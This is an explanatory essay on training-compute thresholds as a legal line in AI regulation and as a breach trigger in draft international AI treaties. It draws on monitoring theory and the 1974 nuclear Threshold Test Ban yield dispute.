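# Training-compute thresholds as the test of breach in AI treaties, and how algorithmic efficiency weakens them

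## Training compute and its use as a legal line

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that apply to a model once that number passes a fixed figure, such as 10^26. Such a figure is called a training-compute threshold, "compute" meaning computation. People who draft international agreements on AI have adopted thresholds of this kind for a harder task. States that hold back their own AI development on condition that their rivals do the same need to agree in advance on an event that shows when a rival has stopped complying. A training run above a fixed number of operations is one candidate. This section begins with the domestic laws because they made the numbers familiar and because the fullest arguments for relying on compute at all developed around them.

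### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Chip makers state hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and readers easily confuse the total number of operations with the rate because writers often use "FLOPS" for both. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the rate the car's speed.

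*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives an example using the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 A100s running for a week, or about 10,000 running for a year. Real runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time, waiting for data or for other chips.

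A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model, before any chip has started work. For a dense language model (one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text) the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of six comes from two passes over each token. The forward pass multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The same model would reach 10^26 FLOP if trained on about 42 trillion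 tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, N is the number of parameters used per token.

This estimate is for pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge and varied dataset. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference, the use of the finished model, also uses compute, especially in "reasoning" systems that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Legal rules differ on which of these stages count towards the total.

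### Why regulators chose compute

Training lowers a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data, such as the next token in a text. Researchers have found that loss falls fairly regularly as training compute rises, and they call these regularities scaling laws. More compute allows developers to use more parameters and more data, and models with lower loss have tended to do better on practical tasks. Developers acted on this pattern, and according to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010, doubling about every six months.

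Using training compute to judge how dangerous a model is assumes that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. These correlations are all loose. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of those tasks even larger models did better again. On other tasks, loss fell gradually while capability jumped suddenly, or seemed to jump because of how researchers scored the task. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well a society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

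They also said it would become cruder if pre-training came to matter less to a model's final capabilities, and they expected any such change to be gradual. The change appears to have begun. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, although more compute in pre-training continues to help.

Because the link is this loose, much of the appeal of compute is practical. A regulator who wants to impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft, needs a measure that is available before the model exists. Compute can be estimated in advance because companies have to plan and budget for large runs carefully. Regulators can't test capability until there is a model, or count users until it is on the market.

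Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small firms and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. They assume that an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they acknowledge is optimistic. These are 2024 prices for the final pre-training run alone, and they exclude staff and experiments. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, including data, labour and compute, at hundreds of millions of dollars now. This cost barrier falls over time. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips. At that rate, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026.

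Another argument for using compute is that it is hard to evade. If the training method stays the same, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, but could adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. The condition about method matters because better methods lower the compute that a given capability requires. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this and class it as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is reasonable for a domestic regulator but less useful to a state watching a rival, because the rival gains the capability either way.

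Heim and Koessler mention that outside parties could verify compute without seeing a developer's secrets, and that this might support commitments between states. Their main recommendation is much more modest. They say regulators should use a compute threshold as an initial filter to select models for notification and closer study, then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide which safeguards a model needs. Pistillo and colleagues take the same position.

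A compute threshold used as a filter can be imprecise. If it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on reports and tests. Heim and Koessler note that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, but they do not think the exact choice of method is critical, given how fast the totals grow. At fourfold growth a year, a 20 per cent disagreement over the size of a run corresponds to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. Few regulators would worry about that, but the same disagreement would be more serious if it concerned whether a rival state had crossed an agreed line.

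### What the thresholds do in law

The European Union has the lowest training-compute threshold now in force, at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that legislators initially set this figure to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then making. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, states that a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds the threshold. A model with such capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

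The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as part of that class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Its guidelines of July 2025 use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

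In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It included integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, so developers could not avoid the threshold by using them in place of floating-point operations. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about current or planned training, describe how they protected the model, and share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

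The order's second threshold covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking between the chips. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order, including both thresholds, on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

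State law still uses the order's compute threshold, although the order is no longer in force. California's Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold, so its duties apply before the run gets there.

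Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year. Its review must consider factors including whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this.

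New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same definition and revenue line as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

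Earlier bills combined the operations threshold with a minimum compute cost. An earlier New York State Senate text covered a model above 10^26 operations only if its compute cost more than $100 million. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Current laws define the model by operations alone and apply a financial threshold to the company's revenue instead.

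None of these rules forbids a training run because of its size. New York's wording comes closest. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and failure to file carries a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. A company that has filed may train at 10^26, 10^27 or beyond, as may one that meets its duties in California. In Europe, crossing 10^25 brings obligations, but there is no ceiling. Draft treaties that would prohibit runs above a threshold have borrowed the unit from these laws for a much more demanding purpose.

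### Which models have crossed the lines

Compute figures are most reliable for open models, because their developers publish the quantities that the formula needs. Meta's July 2024 technical report on Llama 3.1 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D estimate gives the same result. For closed models, outsiders have to estimate compute from clues about the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025 it had counted more than thirty models that it believed to be above the European line of 10^25 FLOP, so the line no longer singled out only a few models.

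Far fewer models have public estimates above 10^26. The clearest cases are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated in 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 each. These estimates rest on inferences about hardware and could be off by a large factor, but they would have to be about five times too high for either model to fall below 10^26.

Comparable public estimates are lacking for the closed models of 2026, and official figures might not settle the matter. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that existing compute thresholds have relied on figures reported by developers, and that no jurisdiction he examined had built an independent technical means of checking them. A developer therefore knows whether its 2026 model passed 10^26, but nearly everyone else has to trust the developer's figure or guess.

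## What an event must be like to count as a breach

A law or treaty can use a training-compute threshold, measured in operations, in three ways. It can require developers to report training runs above the threshold, which is the main use in the laws of California and the European Union. It can forbid such runs. It can also entitle a rival state to suspend its own restraint, on the ground that such a run shows defection, meaning that the other side has abandoned restraint it promised on condition that others restrained themselves too. An event that the parties agree in advance to treat as grounds for suspending restraint is a breach trigger.

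A mistake does the most harm when a compute threshold is the test of breach. Some imprecision is tolerable in a reporting rule, and a government that has wrongly banned a harmless model can grant an exemption or amend the law. But if a state wrongly concludes that its rival has exceeded a treaty threshold, it may restart its own large training runs. The compliant rival then sees a real violation and has reason to respond in kind, so the agreement can end even though neither side intended to cheat. Missing a real violation is also more serious between states. A regulator can still act against a model it overlooked, but a state that keeps complying while its rival trains may be unable to catch up.

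A treaty can set one compute level for forbidding training runs and another for allowing the parties to suspend their restraint. For example, it might forbid runs above 10^26 FLOP but allow suspension only on evidence of a run above 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The gap leaves room for measurement error, but it also lets a state train somewhat above the limit with little risk.

### The argument for a fixed number

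The argument for using a FLOP total as the trigger has four premises:

1. The total is well defined, so that honest experts with full access to a developer's records would arrive at nearly the same figure.
2. The other side can establish that figure, or at least whether it exceeds the limit, without relying on the developer's word.
3. Crossing the limit tracks the capability that the parties fear. Runs above it tend to produce that capability and runs below it do not.
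4. The link between the limit and the capability lasts as long as the agreement.

If all four premises hold, the other parties have good reason to respond when the threshold is crossed and to keep restraining themselves when it is not. But the premises can fail separately. Two governments could agree on how to count operations and still have no means of counting a rival's, or they could monitor very accurately a number that has little to do with danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even solid proof that a model took fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the rule addresses the concern behind it, which needs a separate analysis.

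Their paper is about how states could check each other's compliance, which they divide into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared uses of its chips were what it claimed, and that it has no undeclared uses. They think states could eventually do both, with methods ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, although engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

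The damage depends on which premise fails. A badly defined compute total leads to disputes between parties acting in good faith. Poor monitoring leads to false accusations and missed violations. If the link between compute and capability is weak at the start or weakens later, a rival can acquire the capability the other parties feared without crossing the limit, and they have no agreed ground for responding. A trigger defined by capability would avoid this last problem, but the parties would have to test each other's most closely guarded models.

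### Material breach and the state's responsibility

Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), one state's violation of a treaty can free another from its promises only if it is a "material breach". A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the ...". A ban on large training runs would be essential to a treaty whose purpose was to stop them. The definition refers to the importance of the provision but not the size of the violation, and lawyers disagree over whether a trivial violation is enough. A run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP under a limit of 10^26 would raise this dispute unless the treaty had settled it in advance.

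If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other can terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more parties, the others can do so by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach "radically changes the position of every party". An agreement on AI restraint would probably be of that kind, because each state holds back only if the others do, so one material breach could allow every complying party to suspend its obligations.

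The Convention's default procedure is slow for this purpose. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. If one objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second, the speed named in President Biden's revoked order, would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so a state complaining about a run in progress would probably have to plead urgency. Article 60 leaves intact any provision that a treaty makes for its own breach, so the parties can avoid this delay by naming a FLOP total as the triggering event and specifying what each side may do when it occurs.

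Article 72 releases the parties from their obligations only during a suspension and requires them not to obstruct the treaty's return. But a model trained during the suspension would still exist afterwards, so a state that had suspended the treaty by mistake could not restore the earlier position just by stopping training.

Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee. If negotiators already knew that better methods lower the compute needed for a given capability, their state could hardly invoke the article when the agreed compute threshold stopped reflecting capability. The state would also have no breach to cite, so it would need an amendment or withdrawal clause in the treaty itself.

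Companies carry out many of the largest training runs, but a company that trains above the limit does not itself break the treaty, because the Convention defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound. If the treaty only prohibits the parties from conducting such runs, a private run is not a breach unless the company was acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. To cover other private runs, the treaty must also oblige each state to prevent them.

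A treaty's drafters would also have to decide how strictly to hold a state responsible for training runs on its territory. If a state promises that no run above the limit will take place within its jurisdiction, any such run is a breach, whether or not the government knew about it. If it promises only to take reasonable measures, it may have complied fully even when a company secretly exceeds the limit, and the other side must show both that the run happened and that the government was negligent or complicit. A FLOP total is a much clearer test of breach under the strict version, but a government might hesitate to accept responsibility for every company on its territory.

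The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows one way to assign responsibility. One of its clauses concerns radioactive debris that spreads beyond the borders of the state "under whose jurisdiction or control" an explosion takes place. Similar wording in an AI treaty would cover a company's data centre on a state's own soil. It would be less clear when a company from one country rents chips in another, because one state might have jurisdiction over the site and the other over the company.

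### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the treaty is clear and the states have a monitoring system that raises an alarm when it finds signs of a forbidden run. How far a state should believe the alarm depends on how often the system detects real violations, how often it accuses the innocent, and how likely cheating was in the first place. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies the standard rule of probability to this problem:

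chance of cheating, given an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ [(prior × detection rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

The prior is the chance of cheating that the observer would have assumed without the alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the prior is 5 per cent in a given year, that the system detects 80 per cent of violations, and that it raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years in which the rival complies. In 1,000 years, the rival would cheat in 50, and the system would catch it in 40 of them. The rival would comply in the other 950, and the system would raise a false alarm in 95 of them. Of the 135 alarms, 40 would be correct, or about 30 per cent.

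| Prior chance of cheating | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm means cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |

When cheating is this rare, reducing false alarms makes an alarm much stronger evidence of cheating, while perfect detection barely helps. The last row shows why two governments, or two factions in one government, can rationally read the same evidence differently. A government that already saw an even chance of its rival cheating would treat the alarm as near proof.

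False alarms also accumulate. If errors in different years are independent, a state that complies for ten years under this system has a 65 per cent chance of facing at least one false alarm. A treaty that allowed suspension on any alarm would probably not last a decade, even if every party complied.

Whether a state should act on an alarm also depends on how much harm each error would do. O'Neill compares the value of accusing and not accusing in each case. His rule can be rearranged to show that a state should respond when the chance of cheating exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the loss from accusing an innocent state and M is the loss from letting a real violation pass. If the losses are equal, the chance must exceed 50 per cent, so an alarm that indicates a 30 per cent chance of cheating is too weak. If M is four times F, the chance need only exceed 20 per cent, and the same alarm is strong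 enough. A 30 per cent chance justifies a response once M is more than about 2.3 times F.

States that mainly fear a rival's secret lead will want the trigger close to the limit, so that they can act on weaker evidence. States more worried about restarting a race by mistake will want it further above the limit or will ask for a second kind of evidence. The parties may weigh these risks differently, but they have to agree on one trigger.

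Requiring stronger evidence of a breach reduces false alarms, but it also reduces the number of violations caught. Only better monitoring can improve both. O'Neill therefore criticises the American practice, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described in 1979, of rating a monitoring system by its chance of detecting a violation. A system that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score. Likewise, a claim that monitors could detect 90 per cent of forbidden training runs would mean little without the false-alarm rate.

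The prior probability of cheating is not fixed either, because a state that knows it is likely to be caught has less reason to cheat. O'Neill models this as a small game, with illustrative payoffs, in which one state decides whether to cheat and the other whether to accuse. A poor monitoring system signals guilt in 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of innocent cases. A better one does so in 76 and 10 per cent. The better system cuts the chance of cheating from 53 to 12 per cent and leaves the observer better off overall. But the chance that an alarm is correct falls from 63 to 50 per cent, because cheating is now much rarer. Even a good system can therefore leave a state unsure how to respond to an alarm.

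### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had a long dispute over a numerical limit of this kind. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, so that neither side could evade the first treaty by calling a weapons test peaceful.

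The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests came from a political bargain. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a delegation member's recollection, describes how the negotiators left the permitted yield to the leaders. According to *The Politics of Verification* by van der Vink and Paine (1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could readily monitor all three levels. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 was most likely chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme and removed a possible Soviet advantage in large tests.

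Monitors estimated the yield of a test from the waves that it sent through the Earth. They first measured the P wave, the fast compression wave that usually reaches a distant station first, and averaged the readings from many stations into a magnitude. They then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

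The United States derived the constants A and B from its own tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a larger signal than an American one of the same yield, and the bias correction had to allow for this. American officials had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. A US test in Alaska in 1965 had an announced yield of 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300.

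The estimates also varied. In 1974, American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would lie between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, calculated that with this uncertainty, if a state tested 20 devices at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more.

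The office compared the problem to a speed limit, which police enforce only against drivers who are clearly above it. By that standard, it suggested, a measured yield of 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. Such a margin works better when instruments are more precise. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, about a quarter of tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would measure above 190. With a factor of 1.3, about 4 per cent would.

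The two states began to observe the treaty in 1976, and US Air Force monitors soon reported Soviet tests well over the limit. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, and in effect accepted more false alarms in return for fewer missed violations. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

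The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that even the partial correction was an excuse, introduced by the Carter administration to avoid a confrontation, and that the pattern of tests at the Shagan River site strongly suggested real violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that failure to account properly for the geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating.

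The evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. Van der Vink and Paine report that a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons under the best estimate of the correction, but that all were within the scatter expected from a state that complied. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A Norwegian station had measured four of them using another type of wave, and its figures agreed with the published ones to within a factor of 1.3. The published yields were the Soviets' own, so they could not prove compliance alone. The critics' complaint about procedure was fair, because the United States had changed the conversion formula after the accusations began. If the two sides had calibrated their test sites before the limit took effect, they would have had much less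 to argue about.

Part of the argument was over how to interpret the uncertainty in yield estimates. The Defense Department told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". The Office of Technology Assessment found this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below. The chance of three such tests all being measured that low was about one in 64,000. A country cannot rely on random error to hide a violation, because the error is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it.

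Systematic error helps a cheat more if it makes every estimate too low and the cheat knows this. Estimates of a rival's training compute could well have this kind of error. If monitors overestimated how often the rival's chips were idle, they would underestimate the compute used in every run, and the rival would know the true figure.

Because weapons designers could not predict yields exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union attached an understanding to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. An AI developer has less excuse for exceeding a compute limit by accident, since it can count operations during a training run and stop before the limit. A similar allowance in an AI treaty would mainly cover disagreements over how to count operations.

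The United States never treated the alleged violations as a reason to resume large tests. Both sides said they were observing the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty, and the Reagan administration pressed for stricter verification. It wanted to use CORRTEX, a method that measures how fast the shock wave expands with a cable buried near the device. Officials claimed that CORRTEX had an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3 and then made that figure the new standard, although a factor of two had been acceptable in 1974. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140, and the State Department declared that the test complied.

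The two sides later agreed on detailed verification rules, including seismic monitoring of all tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Earlier that year, the US government had softened its accusation, saying that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large.

Van der Vink and Paine attribute much of the delay to officials who opposed any further limits on testing and found the uncertainty useful. The foreword to a 1985 book by Krass, a specialist in verification, says more generally that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Clearer measurements would have removed one ground for accusation, but people who wanted such grounds would probably have kept looking for them.

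The United States could argue for so long without much risk because a test somewhat above 150 kilotons gave the Soviet Union little military advantage. Each side had been free to test much larger devices for almost two years after signing, and each assumed that the other had the data it needed for its next generation of weapons. Large tests then became even less important as missiles grew more accurate and extrapolation from small tests improved. Better training methods would affect a FLOP limit differently, by making the runs below it more capable. A single forbidden run might also matter far more than a single forbidden test, because it produces a finished model that the state can copy and use. The odds of one in 64,000 depended on repeated tests, but a state that wanted one very large model would have to escape detection only once.

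## The thresholds written into draft agreements

The proposed treaty limits on training compute come from researchers and campaigners, since no governments are known to have negotiated over one. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, by contrast, came from negotiations between two governments.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for the international control of AI in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that four name a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest ban, which would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set the ban at 10^27 FLOP and limit the speed of computing clusters.

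The remaining proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a "pause button" for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban at 10^25 FLOP, but the published text contains no ban at that level. It mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals "often cite", and says that crossing it would bring "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the listing may reflect what the group intended.

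| Proposal | Ban on training runs | Licence or monitoring for training runs | Ban on clusters | Licence or monitoring for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP; above 10^23 for further training of older models | Above 10^22 FLOP | None by speed | Above 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None of their own; they cite 10^25 FLOP | No figure | None of their own; they cite 10^20 FLOP/s | No figure |
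| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^19 FLOP/s | Above 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^20 FLOP/s | Above 10^18 FLOP/s |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. Aguirre's ceiling for a cluster is therefore about 100,000 H100s, and Miotti's is about 10,000.

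Limits on a cluster's speed reinforce limits on total training compute. A cluster running continuously at Aguirre's ceiling would take 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Miotti's ceiling it would take more than three years, so a developer with a single legal cluster could hardly exceed the training limit.

### How one draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until developers can do so safely. The draft consists of treaty articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

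Article IV lets anyone carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can begin, the government responsible must report it and give access to the training code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. A technical body that the agreement would create can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The article forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, but the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

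The permission rule would apply even to small training runs. By the commentary's figures, 16 H100s could complete a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks. If France joined the agreement, a French university would need the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors for such a run.

Each party promises not to conduct forbidden runs and not to "permit" anyone in its jurisdiction, including private companies, to conduct them. If this were the only obligation, a government deceived by a company could argue that it had permitted nothing. Article I is stricter because it obliges each party to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders.

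The draft also requires each party, within 120 days, to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and send the technical body a list of locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. Each party must update its list at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. According to the commentary, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a forbidden run on a single unregistered cluster would be very slow.

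The draft exempts models trained before the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of their developers had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to copy. No treaty could stop people from using those copies, but it could stop them from making large changes, so the draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training and forbids it above 10^23 FLOP. Owners could keep running and selling their existing models, and improve them within that limit.

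### What would follow a violation

A government that discovers a forbidden run must report it to the technical body and stop it. The draft is much harsher on a government that is unwilling to do this. Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaks the limits on training "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state caught with a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could not defend itself by showing it was building a translation model. An unapproved run above 10^22 FLOP also breaks Article IV, so the same assumption would probably apply.

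A state that suspects another of a violation must ordinarily first ask it for an explanation. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to an Executive Council, which can order an inspection of the suspected site. The accused must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

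The Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. Article III makes no exception for an accused member, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The procedure might work well against a smaller state, but it gives the two main rivals no way to reach a binding judgement about each other.

Article XII fills this gap by letting each party act alone. A party with "credible evidence" that another is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party should try milder steps first, such as sanctions. The Council reviews each action afterwards, again by consensus. The draft sets no standard of proof for credible evidence. In a dispute between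 the United States and China, the accuser would in practice decide whether a violation had occurred and what to do about it.

The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation. A government that knew it was innocent would find that promise hard to keep after a strike on its data centres. O'Neill compared the harm from a false accusation with the harm from a missed violation, and here both would be enormous. A false accusation could start a war, and Scher and colleagues believe that a missed violation could lead to human extinction. The draft also has no gap between the amount of compute it forbids and the amount that can justify a response, so a disagreement of a few per cent over how much was used could matter a great deal. The main protection against that is the requirement that any response be proportionate.

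The speed of large clusters is another difficulty. On the commentary's assumptions about chip performance, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours. In the five days that an accused state has to answer a question, the same cluster could perform more than 4 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues hope that the deadlines are short enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but suggest that even five days may be too long. With a limit this low and clusters this large, an inquiry would almost always begin after the run had ended, so the safeguard has to be continuous monitoring of the chips.

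If one party cheats, the articles on disputes and protective action allow the others to stop it but do not release them from their own limits on training. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The general rule in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention might still let a party suspend the agreement after a material breach. Scher and colleagues would regard suspension as a disaster, because they think superintelligence built by any state would endanger every state.

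### Why the draft limits operations

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do. They limit training operations instead, partly because developers can estimate the total before a run starts, which is also a reason domestic regulators chose this measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that timing matters so much to them because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. Another objection, from Al Ramiah and colleagues, is that capability tests cannot reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for.

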